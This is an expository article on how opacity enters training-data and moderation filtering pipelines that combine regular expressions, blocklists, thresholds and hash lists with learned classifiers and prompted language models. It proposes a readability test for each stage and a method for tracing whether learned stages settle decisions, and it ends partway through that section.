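# How opacity spreads through filtering pipelines that mix hand-written rules and learned classifiers

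## What a filtering cascade is, and what it means for a stage to be opaque

A filtering cascade is a chain of programs that sorts data one item at a time. Developers of language models use them to choose which of billions of web pages go into a training set, and social platforms use them to find posts and pictures that break platform rules. Each step in the chain, called a stage, either decides what happens to an item (keeping it, removing it or masking part of it) or passes it on.

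Some stages are rules that people write by hand. Others are learned, which means their behaviour comes from parameters, numbers that a training procedure fitted to examples. Large cascades usually contain both, which makes them awkward to review. A reviewer can follow the rules in the source code line by line until a line calls a model, but the code doesn't show how the model reaches its output.

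### The parts of a cascade

The simplest hand-written stage is a regular expression, a pattern that describes strings of characters. The pattern `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, which is the format of a US Social Security number. It also matches a spare-part number in the same format.

A blocklist is a list of words, names or other strings that triggers an action whenever an item contains one of them. In 2020, Raffel and colleagues used one to build C4, an English corpus of web text, removing any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports a later team's objection that such lists also catch legal and medical pages. Platforms also keep blocklists of whole files. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023),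 an account of industry practice by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes automated systems that compare each upload with databases of known banned material and block publication if they find a match. Databases shared between platforms may hold only fingerprints computed from the files.

A heuristic threshold compares a count or a ratio with a fixed number. Rae and colleagues discarded documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and documents in which a repeated line made up over 30% of the text. Many later corpora copied these rules. A page of 49 words can still have value, because the word count is only an easily computed proxy for quality. Albalak and colleagues list such rules' complete reliance on surface statistics as a drawback.

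A trained classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category such as "toxic" or "English", usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers collect examples that people have labelled, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its scores fit the labels. Keller (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation*, stresses how much the performance of these models depends on the trade-offs platforms make in designing and deploying them.

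One such trade-off is how to turn the score into a decision. Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into a utility function, which gives the item a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the number into an action. For a classifier, the selection mechanism is usually one more threshold, and developers set it at very different levels. C4 includes only pages to which a language detector gave a probability of at least 0.99 of being English. Two later corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, used another detector with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.5 respectively.

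A routing decision determines which stage, if any, handles an item next. One common kind of router on platforms uses the classifier's confidence. Ofcom describes services that take an item down immediately when the confidence is high enough and otherwise hold it for human review, in which a moderator looks at the item and decides. Moderators may pass hard cases to more experienced colleagues or to senior leaders. An escalation is any move to a stage that uses more resources or to a person.

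Put together, an invented cascade for toxic comments might look like this:

```
any word on the blocklist        -> remove
fewer than 3 words               -> keep
score = toxicity_model(comment)
    score 0.95 or more           -> remove
    score 0.20 or less           -> keep
    anything between             -> human reviewer
```

The comment "you people are vermin" contains no word on the blocklist and is four words long, so it reaches the model. If the model returns 0.71, a person decides. The blocklist removes a comment that quotes a listed slur to complain about it before the comment reaches the model.

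A cascade for personal data, equally invented, has the same build:

```
\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}                -> mask the match
any name on the customer list    -> mask the name
spans = name_model(document)
    score 0.80 or more           -> mask the span
    score 0.40 or less           -> leave it
    anything between             -> human reviewer
```

Here the first stage masks any Social Security number it finds and still sends the changed document to the next stage, because a page with such a number may well contain a name too.

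### Why the cheap stages come first

The reason is the volume of data. Common Crawl, the archive from which many training sets start, held about 250 billion web pages when Albalak and colleagues wrote, and was growing by three to five billion a month. They report that fastText, a widely used language classifier, processes 1,000 documents per second on one processor core. At that rate, the whole archive would take about eight years on one core, or about three days on a thousand. A model a hundred times slower would need almost eight hundred years on one core.

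Suppose a light stage uses *c*₁ units of compute per item and settles a share *r* of the items, and a heavier stage uses *c*₂ units per item. Running the light stage first uses an average of *c*₁ + (1 − *r*)*c*₂ units per item, compared with *c*₂ for the heavier stage alone, so it saves compute whenever *c*₁ is less than *r* times *c*₂. Dolma's language filter removed 61.7% of web pages. If the next stage uses a hundred times as much compute per page, running the language filter first cuts total compute by about three fifths.

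On platforms, the expensive stage is human review. Meta's Oversight Board, in a disclosure that Ofcom cites, reported that Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in late 2021. A few services, such as the children's app Lego Life, have people review everything before publication. How much reaches a person also depends on the kind of content. Pinterest reported that in the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools made 99% of its spam removals and 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour.

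Some stages that need little compute are learned classifiers. A language filter that uses fastText, for example, is fast but trained. Language filtering tends to come at or near the start of a training-data pipeline, so a learned stage may well have removed most of the pages before the first word-count rule runs.

### Three complaints that go by the name of opacity

People who call a filter opaque may mean different things. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of technical skill, and by the way learned models work.

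Secrecy means that somebody has the information and withholds it. Native speakers set the language-confidence threshold for each language in ROOTS, a multilingual training corpus, but the ROOTS paper does not disclose the numbers. Some platforms write detailed guidelines for their moderators and never publish them. In both cases, publishing the information would remove the opacity.

Opacity that comes from a lack of skill depends on the reader. A lawyer who has never programmed can't read the pattern for Social Security numbers above, but could learn to in an afternoon or ask a colleague to explain it.

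Neither remedy works for trained parameters. If a platform published its whole toxicity classifier, an expert reader would have a file of, say, a hundred million numbers. A simple text classifier turns each fragment of a comment into a row of such numbers, averages the rows, multiplies the average by further numbers and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The expert understands each of these operations and can look up every value, but nobody can conclude anything about the comment from seeing that parameter 41,207 is 0.0183. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel 2020, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*). Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and deals only with the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. A code reviewer needs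 the same restriction, since otherwise every unpublished regular expression would count as opaque.

Philosophers disagree about where this remaining opacity lies. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know them all. On the weaker definition, the regular expression is opaque to the lawyer in the morning but may be clear by evening. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity so closely to people's limitations and argues that some opacity, including in machine learning, does not arise from them at all. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that "opacity" is used in the debate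 both for a property of the system and for the situation of the human user. A reviewer doesn't have to settle this if they always judge opacity for the same reader, someone competent with access to every file.

### A working test for a readable stage

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two demands that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch in a decision tree stands for "all patients with blood pressure over 150".

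Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with the hardware and data used at the time. A team can have one without the others. For example, it might have an accurate flow chart of a comment filter but not know that last Tuesday's run loaded an old blocklist.

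A narrower test is usually enough for reviewing a cascade stage by stage. A stage is readable if a reviewer who has the code and the lists can tell what it will do with any item they are given, without running a model. A stage is opaque if the reviewer can get its result only by running the model.

A reviewer may search a list with a text editor, since that is still reading. The reviewer may not work through a neural network's multiplications with pencil and paper, because that is running the model by hand. Creel grants that, for a smaller network, someone could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the classification. That person still could not tell why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron contributed.

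A stage can pass the test even if its verdict is bad. The blocklist that removes a complaint about a slur passes easily, because the reviewer can foresee the removal, point to the line responsible and object to it. Human moderators do not pass, because their decisions are not in the code. Lipton remarks that people have none of the kinds of transparency that participants in the debate demand of models.

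Lipton also gives the best reason to distrust this kind of test. He denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable, and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. If transparency means being able to take in the whole model at once, he is right, and a blocklist of 50,000 entries fails. But he also notes that a decision tree can be enormous while the path any one case takes through it stays short, so a large model can need little work to reach a single result. The working test is based on that amount of work, so the blocklist passes, because anyone can check whether a comment contains a listed word even though nobody can hold all 50,000 in mind.

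Creel objects to Lipton, and to Humphreys before him, that following one input to one output does not make a whole system transparent. A program might have a single easy path, such as one that ends at once in an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. The test therefore covers any item, not just a convenient example. It still requires less than Creel wants, which is knowledge of how the parts work together. Her example is a climate model that has grown over the years by kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no principled reason behind them. Although competent people wrote every line, the program as a whole may still be opaque. A cascade can grow the same way, with one exception added per complaint, and a reviewer who can work out each rule's verdict on each item may still have a poor grasp of what the rules do together.

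Most regular expressions, blocklists and word counts pass the test and most neural classifiers fail it, though some stages are hard to place.

### Two questions for someone reading the code

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a San Francisco meeting of some 45 researchers and practitioners, argues that openness can make AI systems safer because it permits independent scrutiny. It also reports a growing recognition that safety is a property of whole systems at least as much as of single models. A reviewer who opens a filtering system's repository to check the whole system may find four hundred lines of rules and one line that calls a classifier.

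Counting lines can't settle whether that one line makes the whole cascade opaque, because it may affect almost every item or almost none. Colleagues may therefore disagree about whether the system is a black box because it contains a neural network or auditable because nearly all of it is rules.

The other question is whether the routing decision, made in the line of code after the call to the model, counts as a rule because somebody wrote it down, or as part of the model whose score it uses. In the toxicity cascade above, that line sends a comment to a human reviewer if its score lies between 0.20 and 0.95. The line is as easy to read as any other code in the repository, and the reviewer can change both limits. But which comments reach a person still depends on scores that nobody can read off the model's parameters.

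## Classifying each stage by where its content came from

A review of a cascade starts with a list of its stages. Copying the function names out of the main file isn't enough, because a call to an imported library can hide a trained model, and a single function can contain several stages. For each stage on the list, the reviewer asks:

- Can a competent person read the content that decides the verdict, whether that is a pattern, a word list, a number or a set of parameters?
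- Who or what produced that content?
- Can someone edit it and know in advance which items the edit will affect?

The answer about reading determines whether a stage passes the working test. Reviewers use the origin to identify who, if anyone, can give reasons for the content, and the answer about editing to judge whether the team could repair the stage without side effects. Origin is an unreliable guide to readability. The assumption that people write readable things and machines produce opaque ones is right for a short regular expression and a large neural network, but wrong for much of what lies between them.

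### Regular expressions, short and long

A short hand-written regular expression is the easiest kind of stage to understand. A competent colleague can read it, and an edit affects only strings that contain the edited part. People still make mistakes, though. In *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, Chapman, Wang and Stolee tested 60 short patterns on 180 people recruited online, most of whom had programmed before. About 30 people saw each pattern and judged which of five strings it would match, a task on which guessing would score about 50%. They averaged 94% on `(:|;)`, which matches a colon or a semicolon, but 66% on `([\072\073])`, which matches the same two characters written as octal codes.

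The two patterns behave identically, so the gap comes from notation, and a table of character codes would close it. *Exploring Tools and Strategies Used During Regular Expression Composition Tasks*, by Bai, Clee and colleagues, summarizes earlier studies as finding that developers can accurately tell whether a string matches an expression. Short expressions pass the working test because it allows the reader reference tables and time.

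Long regular expressions have a worse reputation for readability. *Regexes are Hard* (Michael, Donohue and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17 of them. 70% disagreed that regular expressions are more readable than other code, and one participant explained that they become less common where teams review code, because reviewers often can't read them. Many developers reuse expressions, for instance from popular Stack Overflow answers, so a "hand-written" pattern may have come from a stranger. Programming languages also interpret some patterns differently, so the reviewer has to know which language runs the expression.

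Neither study measured how often competent people misjudge an expression several hundred characters long. Michael and colleagues asked for opinions and experiences, and Chapman and colleagues trimmed their patterns to little more than the feature under test. Length may not be the main obstacle. For the numbers from 1 to 999, Chapman and colleagues ranked `[1-9]|[1-9][0-9]|[1-9][0-9][0-9]` as easier to understand than the much shorter `[1-9][0-9]{0,2}`.

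A long expression still counts as readable because a team can usually make it easier to read without changing what it does, which nobody knows how to do for a neural network. For example, if a pattern takes a competent reader a day to work through, someone can split it into ten named patterns, each with a comment, that give the same verdicts.

### Word lists and who wrote them

Word lists are easier to read than most expressions, and a reviewer can often find their faults without running anything. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering behind ELMOD, a small German and English language model for mobile devices. The filter uses the German and English versions of a public list of obscenities, and removes a text only if listed words make up more than 0.5% of it. This threshold is meant to spare texts with an isolated profanity, but it fails for any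 text shorter than 200 words, where one listed word exceeds 0.5%. The filter would remove a 150-word film review for a single listed swear word.

A human-readable blocklist can affect a large share of a dataset. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted a training set with little discussion of AI, and their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Adding one common word to such a list might remove millions more documents, but the reviewer would still know that these were the ones containing the word.

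Language models now write blocklists too, including a 6,178-term list for filtering training data. The model generates the terms once. After that, the stage compares strings just as it would with a hand-written list, so a reviewer can predict every verdict and remove any entry knowing what effect that will have.

The machine origin matters instead because nobody can explain the choice of entries. Reviewers can spot wrong entries by reading the list, but not missing ones. They can ask a human compiler which sources they searched and what they decided to leave out, but for a model the closest substitute is a record of the prompt and the model version. Many hand-made lists have nearly the same problem, since teams copy them from public repositories and never meet the people who added the words.

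A reviewer can read a machine-written list as long as it stays fixed. If the model generates a new list on every run, the reviewer needs the saved list from the run in question. Creel calls this kind of knowledge about a particular run "run transparency."

### FineWeb's search for thresholds

The numbers in a filter can have stranger origins than the words. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Earlier teams had mostly designed heuristic filters by looking through the data. Penedo and colleagues wanted a more systematic method and found its starting point by accident.

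They had removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working backwards from the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. To find out what they had lost, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had survived and another on the text they had thrown out, after removing the duplicates within it. The surviving text was worse, with more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This gave the team a better version of the snapshot, with duplicates removed only within it, and a worse version, with duplicates removed across all snapshots.

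They computed over 50 statistics on both versions, such as the number of lines, the average word length and the amount of repetition. Where the two distributions differed clearly, they used the histograms to place a tentative cut-off where the worse version had more documents than the better one. For example, documents in which the share of lines ending in punctuation was below 0.12 were much more common in the worse version, so they set the tentative cut-off at 0.12. This process produced 16 candidate filters.

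The next step was a series of ablation runs, in which researchers train models that are identical except for their data and compare the results. Penedo and colleagues applied the candidates to a 2019 snapshot and trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each. For every version of the data they trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on a set of standard benchmarks. They kept the three filters that raised the scores most:

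- Remove a document if at most 0.12 of its lines end in punctuation. This removed 10.14% of tokens.
- Remove it if at least 0.1 of its characters are in duplicated lines. This removed 12.47%. Rae and colleagues, who introduced the rule, had set the limit at 0.2.
- Remove it if at least 0.67 of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. This removed 3.73%.

Together the three filters removed about 22% of tokens and raised the aggregate score by about 1%. C4's older punctuation rule, which drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation, removed around 30% of tokens by itself.

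There is a good case for calling 0.12 a learned number rather than a hand-written one, because the researchers found it by the same steps used to train a classifier with a single parameter. They started with examples of better and worse text, looked for the value that separated them, and checked how well the result served the final purpose.

On the other hand, people chose which statistics to compute and set the cut-offs by eye from the plots. No algorithm set them by minimising an error, and a colleague with the same histogram might have chosen 0.10.

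The dispute is only about origin and doesn't affect what a reviewer can predict. If six of a page's 50 lines end in punctuation, the share is 0.12 and the filter removes the page. With seven, the share is 0.14 and the page passes. A reviewer can also predict that the filter will remove a 40-line poem with four punctuated line endings, although nobody in the search ever judged a poem, or any other single page, to be bad. If the team lowered the cut-off to 0.10, only pages with a share above 0.10 and up to 0.12 would newly pass. So the filter is readable even if it is called learned, although the reason for the cut-off is in the histograms and benchmark scores rather than the code.

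How easily a reviewer can check a document against a threshold depends on the quantity being compared. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) also searched for cut-offs by training models on the results, but they applied theirs to the scores of two quality classifiers. A document passes if it scores high enough on either one, with cut-offs of 0.025119 and 0.76. Anyone can count punctuated lines and compare the share with 0.12, but a reviewer has to run the classifier to get the score that the pipeline compares with 0.025119.

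A stage can also mix the two kinds of quantity. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses a readability formula that adds the number of words to the number of words with at most three letters, then divides the total by the number of sentences. A document with 300 words, 120 of them that short, in ten sentences scores 42, and higher scores mean harder text. Science, education, technology and medicine pages tend to score high without being bad, so the team set more lenient cut-offs for them. But four trained classifiers decide which pages belong to those categories. A reviewer can calculate the 42 by hand and still not know whether it is too high, because the cut-off depends on the classifiers. The check is therefore opaque by the working test.

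### Hash lists and duplicate filters

Platforms exchange fingerprints of banned files instead of the files themselves. They make these fingerprints with a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that is always the same for the same file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "test" into a string that begins `9f86d081`, which gives a reader no hint of the original word.

A reviewer who has a file can compute its fingerprint, search the list and know the verdict. No trained model is involved, so the stage passes the working test for any given file. But the reviewer can't tell which files are banned by reading the list. If someone had added a political cartoon to a list of terrorist videos, its fingerprint would look like all the others. A reviewer who deleted an entry would know that exactly one file and its copies were now allowed, but not which file.

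A hash list is opaque partly because of secrecy, since whoever compiled it could in principle show the originals. When the originals are child sexual abuse material, an ordinary reviewer can't see them, so independent checking has to happen at the organisation that holds the files. This makes a hash list a borderline case, because a reviewer can check items against the list but can't review the list itself. Some fingerprints are designed to stay similar when somebody crops or recompresses an image. If a trained network computes them, the stage is simply opaque.

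Training-data pipelines contain something similar. Gowtham and colleagues, like Gold and colleagues, find repeated text with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits in which each stored entry switches on several bits. The program can test whether a new piece of text has probably occurred before, but nobody can list what the filter holds. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which groups documents that are at least roughly 75% similar, and kept one document from each group at random. Nothing in this stage was learned, but a reviewer who has a page and the code still can't tell whether the page will be kept without the other pages in the snapshot and a record of the random draw.

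### Linear classifiers

A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and gives each word a weight. To score a comment, it adds up the weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights, the comment from the toxicity cascade might come out like this:

```
starting value   -2.0
you              +0.2
people           +0.3
are               0.0
vermin           +2.6
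total             1.1   -> score 0.75
```

A score of 0.75 sends the comment to a human reviewer. Training produced the weights, but they are as easy to look up as the entries of a word list, and each has a plain meaning. If someone sets the weight of "vermin" to zero, the total falls to −1.5, the score becomes 0.18 and the cascade keeps the comment. The same edit lowers the score of every other comment that contains the word, including one about pest control, but whether a verdict flips depends on all the other words in the comment.

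fastText works like the simple text classifier described earlier, but it is closer to a list of word weights than that description suggests. Multiplying each row of numbers first and averaging afterwards gives the same total, so a patient analyst can reduce the rows to one weight per fragment and category. Parameter 41,207 means nothing by itself, but the combined weight of "vermin" does.

A linear classifier arguably passes the working test on a four-word comment if it only has weights for single words, since the reviewer needs four lookups and a sum. The quality classifier that Gowtham and colleagues trained also uses pairs of neighbouring words, so a 1,000-word web page needs about 2,000 lookups. The reviewer would write a script to do them, which amounts to running the model, so a linear classifier is opaque on web pages. Its one advantage over larger models is that after a run the reviewer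 can list the fragments that contributed most to the score.

### The language filter inside "heuristic" pipelines

The most common learned stage in pipelines described as heuristic is the language filter. Penedo and colleagues describe C4 as heuristic filters applied after langdetect removes the non-English pages. langdetect compares the character sequences in a page with frequency profiles computed from sample texts, so no person wrote down what distinguishes English from Dutch. C4's cut-off is 0.99, while FineWeb uses fastText and keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English.

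Newer pipelines follow the same pattern. In a section headed "Heuristic Filtering", FLUX describes a "deterministic, multi-stage filtering pipeline". Its second step is fastText's language identifier, again with a cut-off of 0.65. "Deterministic" is accurate, because the model's fixed parameters give the same page the same score every time, but a reviewer still has to run the model to get that score.

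Gold and colleagues call their early filters "rule- and gazetteer-based" (a gazetteer is a list of names or terms) and contrast them with learned methods. Their pipeline, too, begins with a language label, which comes from Resiliparse, the library they use to extract text from web pages. They use the label without any score. A reviewer who reads only the pipeline's own code will not learn whether a trained identifier produces the label, because that depends on how Resiliparse works.

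The rule that turns the scores into a label is usually short. *GlotLID* (2023), which introduced an identifier for many less common languages, gives it in one line: the label is the language with the highest probability, or "undetermined" if that probability is below a threshold.

In *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb that uses GlotLID, even the threshold comes from a calculation. The researchers trained models for nine languages at different cut-offs, each removing another 5% of the data. From the results they derived a formula for all languages, which takes the median score of a language's pages and subtracts one standard deviation:

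threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the threshold is their difference, 0.85. If they are 0.50 and 0.30, the difference is 0.20, so the lower limit of 0.3 applies. For German, the pipeline uses 0.821. People wrote the formula but didn't choose that number, which would change if the team ran the calculation on a different crawl.

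These cut-offs can have effects that their names don't suggest. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, also uses GlotLID but sets no minimum score, and it reports what various minimums would do. With no minimum, its HTML pages contain 53.8 billion tokens of academic or scientific text. A minimum of 0.4 leaves 41.8 billion, and 0.5 leaves 26.1 billion, so moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.5 removes over a third of the remaining text. The stricter settings also remove long pages disproportionately, so a filter meant to check for German partly selects by length and content. *RefinedGAW* found these effects by running the identifier on the corpus, and a reviewer could not have learned of them from the line of code that contains the 0.5.

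### Transformers and prompted language models

A transformer is a neural network that processes each word using the words around it, so no word has a fixed weight that a reviewer could look up. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, built a typical filter of this kind for French and English web text. They asked a large language model to rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, then fine-tuned a smaller transformer, which means they trained an existing model further, to reproduce those ratings. They report that the smaller model matched the large model's rating for 8,071 of 10,000 documents. It confused low with high in only 109 cases, but it correctly labelled just 63% of the 1,462 documents rated low.

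A reviewer can find out a few things about a learned classifier from the code. For example, Godey and colleagues truncate each document to 512 tokens, so later text can't affect its score. The rest of the classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters. Nobody can predict which documents a change to one parameter will affect, so the team's practical options are to retrain the model or change how its scores are used.

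A filter can be opaque even if its last step is linear. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained a linear model that scores pages from 0 to 5, with a cut-off of 3. Its inputs are numbers that a transformer computes from the page, rather than words, and no reader knows what any of them stands for. The team had to compare samples from before and after filtering to learn which subjects the filter favours. They found that it strongly favours education and history and reduces business, law and entertainment content.

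The last case, in which a developer filters documents by asking a language model about each one, looks the most readable because the instructions are in ordinary prose. Godey and colleagues' prompt asked about accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. Any reviewer can read that list and object, for instance, that the last criterion is unfair to specialist texts. The prompt at least records what the developers wanted, which a fine-tuned transformer does not.

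A reviewer can't predict the model's answer from the criterion, though. The criterion permits either answer on whether a guide to tax law for freelance translators is useful to a general audience, and the model's parameters determine which one it gives. Godey and colleagues also had the model give a short justification with each rating, but the justification comes from the same run as the rating, so it can't help a reviewer predict the rating.

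A prompt is easy to edit, but the effects of an edit are hard to predict. Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats for their educational ratings before choosing one that builds up the score criterion by criterion. They also told the model to concentrate on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. The purpose of that instruction is clear, but it is hard to tell how it affects any particular page. Even small changes of wording can alter a model's answers, so when Tice and colleagues tested language models with multiple-choice questions, they averaged over eight prompt formats, some of which differed only in details such as "Response:" instead of "Answer:". Adding a word to a blocklist affects only the documents that contain the word, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt could change the rating of any document.

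### Stage types and verdicts

| Stage | Can a reviewer read the content? | Origin of the content | Does an edit have a known local effect? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short regular expression | Yes | A developer | Yes | Readable: a competent reader can work out each match |
| Long regular expression | Yes, slowly | A developer, or a stranger's forum post | Yes, once someone has split it up | Readable: the difficulty is effort, and rewriting reduces it |
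| Hand-made word list | Yes | People, often unknown ones | Yes | Readable: the verdict needs only a search |
| Word list by a language model | Yes | A model, once | Yes, if the list is fixed | Readable: the stage only compares strings, though nobody can explain the gaps |
| Threshold on a countable quantity, found by search | Yes | People and data together | Yes | Readable: the reviewer can do the count, whatever the origin of the number |
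| Duplicate filter | The code, yes | The rest of the collection | Only with the whole collection at hand | Borderline: no model, but the verdict depends on other items |
| Hash list | No | Whoever holds the originals | Yes, but the reviewer can't see for which file | Borderline: the reviewer can check a given file but not survey the list |
| Linear bag-of-words classifier | The weights, yes | Training | The direction of the change only | Readable for a few words; opaque for web pages, which need thousands of lookups |
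| Simple formula with a cut-off chosen by a classifier | The formula, yes | People and training | No | Opaque: the reviewer can't tell which cut-off applies |
| Language identifier with a threshold | The threshold, yes | Training, and sometimes a formula | No | Opaque: only a run gives the score |
| Fine-tuned transformer | No | Training, often on another model's ratings | No | Opaque: no parameter has a meaning that a reader could use |
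| Prompted language model | The instructions, yes | People wrote the prompt; training produced the model | No | Opaque: the instructions state an aim and leave the verdict to the model |

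## Tracing whether a learned stage affects a given decision

After labelling each stage as readable or opaque, a reviewer still has to find out which decisions the opaque stages affect. A classifier can change what happens to documents that a later stage handles, and it can also score a document without affecting the outcome. Since the 1970s, security researchers have worked on the similar problem of whether a secret value in a program can influence a public output.

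### Data dependence and control dependence

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a check that a compiler can run on a program before anyone uses it. Every variable has a security class, such as confidential or nonconfidential, and the compiler certifies the program only if no statement sends information to a class that may not receive it.

They distinguished two ways in which information about a variable x can get into a variable y. In an explicit flow, the program computes y from x, for instance with `y := x + 1`. In an implicit flow, x determines whether the program runs a statement that changes y. The usual names for these relations in program analysis are data dependence and control dependence. One of Denning and Denning's examples of control dependence has two statements, with x equal to either 0 or 1:

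```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

The program never copies x into y, but y always ends up equal to x. This is true even when x is 1 and the program skips the second assignment, because y stays at 1 only if x is not 0.

In a cascade, a stage has a data dependence on a learned stage if it reads the learned stage's output, such as a score, a label or altered text. It has a control dependence if the learned stage determines whether it runs. In the toxicity cascade, the code after the model call has a data dependence because it reads the score, and human review has a control dependence because the score determines whether a reviewer sees the comment.

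Both kinds of dependence pass along a chain, and they can pass from one item to another. Suppose a pipeline filters by language and then removes near-duplicates, keeping one random page from each group. Two near-identical pages score 0.66 and 0.64 for English, and the cut-off is 0.65. The language filter removes the page with 0.64, so the other page has no duplicate left and stays. If both had scored 0.66, the random draw might have removed the page that stayed. Whether that page stays therefore depends partly on the language identifier's score for a different page.

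Control dependence is easy to miss, and for some purposes it hardly matters. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of tracking information in 56 programs with known security problems. Taint analysis, a widely used, lightweight method that follows data dependence and ignores control dependence, was enough to detect most of the problems, but some privacy-related programs also required tracking control dependence. Only five programs contained flows caused by a branch not running, like the skipped assignment above, and tracking those flows revealed no further security problems.

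Taint analysis that tracks only data flow can miss a learned stage's effect on a filter's decisions. Training-data filters usually pass on a page's text unchanged, so the finished corpus contains none of the language identifier's output, even though the identifier helped determine which pages are there. A branch that doesn't run can also affect the outcome, since a comment with a low toxicity score stays up because the removal step doesn't run.

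### Word lists that read machine-made text

Data dependence can make a rule's result opaque even though the rule is readable. For example, a platform needs a transcript to apply a word list to a video, and the transcript often comes from a trained speech recogniser.

Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, searched automatic transcripts of about 7,000 videos from 24 YouTube Kids channels for a list of taboo words. They found words that nobody had spoken, such as "crap" where a presenter said "crab". The speech recognisers also produced transcripts for some videos without any speech, and a few of these transcripts contained toxic language.

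The team ran Google's and Amazon's recognisers on 2,405 Sesame Street videos. Taboo words appeared in 432 of Google's transcripts and 763 of Amazon's. For words the team considered highly inappropriate, the counts were 2 and 122. Some of the milder matches may be words people really spoke, but the videos and the word list were the same for both, so the gap must come largely from the recognisers.

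Translation can cause the same problem by introducing toxicity that is absent from the source. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) calls this "added toxicity". *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced a translation model for 200 languages, used word lists to check translated test sentences. On average, the lists found possible added toxicity in 0.80% of sentences translated out of English and 0.27% of sentences translated into English. The paper left open whether the translations or over-inclusive lists caused the difference, and warned that rates could be higher for other kinds of text. At the lower rate, a platform that translated a million comments into English before applying a blocklist might wrongly remove up to 2,700.

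A reviewer can still predict what the word list will do with a given transcript or translation. But they can't predict the verdict on the video or the original comment without running the recogniser or the translator, so they should count that verdict as learned when tracing decisions. If the platform applies the list to text that no model has produced or altered, such as the title the uploader typed, a reviewer can again predict the verdict from the list alone.

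### Why marking every dependence goes too far

A cautious reviewer could mark everything that depends in any way on a learned stage. Security researchers who track sensitive data this way run into label creep. The system marks every value it computes from a marked one, so the marks spread to harmless data. Staicu and colleagues found that tracking control dependence as well as data dependence increased label creep by over 40%.

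A method that only reads code will always mark too much in some cases. Denning and Denning give this example:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment never runs, because x can't be both zero and nonzero, but their check still counts a flow from z to y. They accepted this because no procedure can determine for every program which flows will occur. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is provably impossible (the halting problem).

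Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep among AI agents that pass information to one another. An agent that received sensitive information stayed marked from then on. Marks spread less when only a few agents had the tools that introduce sensitive data, and when agents communicated directly instead of through intermediaries. No arrangement reliably prevented the spread, so the researchers argue that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove marks.

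Calls to a language model make precise tracing harder still, because no code shows which parts of a prompt the answer uses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Sightline* that analysts usually either ignore flows through the model or assume that every input affects the output. In the open-source programs they examined, 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts did not affect the output. Their tool can remove 43.9–65.6% of the false dependences while missing about 1% of the true ones, but it has to run a model over a recorded call. It therefore helps explain past answers but doesn't let a reviewer predict a verdict by reading.

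Marking every dependence in a filtering cascade has the same drawback. If a language filter comes first, every later stage has a control dependence on it, so the cautious reviewer marks the whole pipeline. But suppose the next stage is the rule against documents with fewer than 50 words, and a page has 30. The page is removed whether the language filter rejects it or passes it to the word-count rule. The language filter determines whether the word-count rule runs, but it doesn't affect whether the page is kept.

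### The settled-by-rules test

The reviewer can avoid this by tracing outcomes instead of stages. A decision is settled if the hand-written rules determine its outcome whatever the learned stages return, and open otherwise. The removal of the 30-word page is settled. The decision on a 500-word page that passes every rule is open, because a low language score would remove the page.

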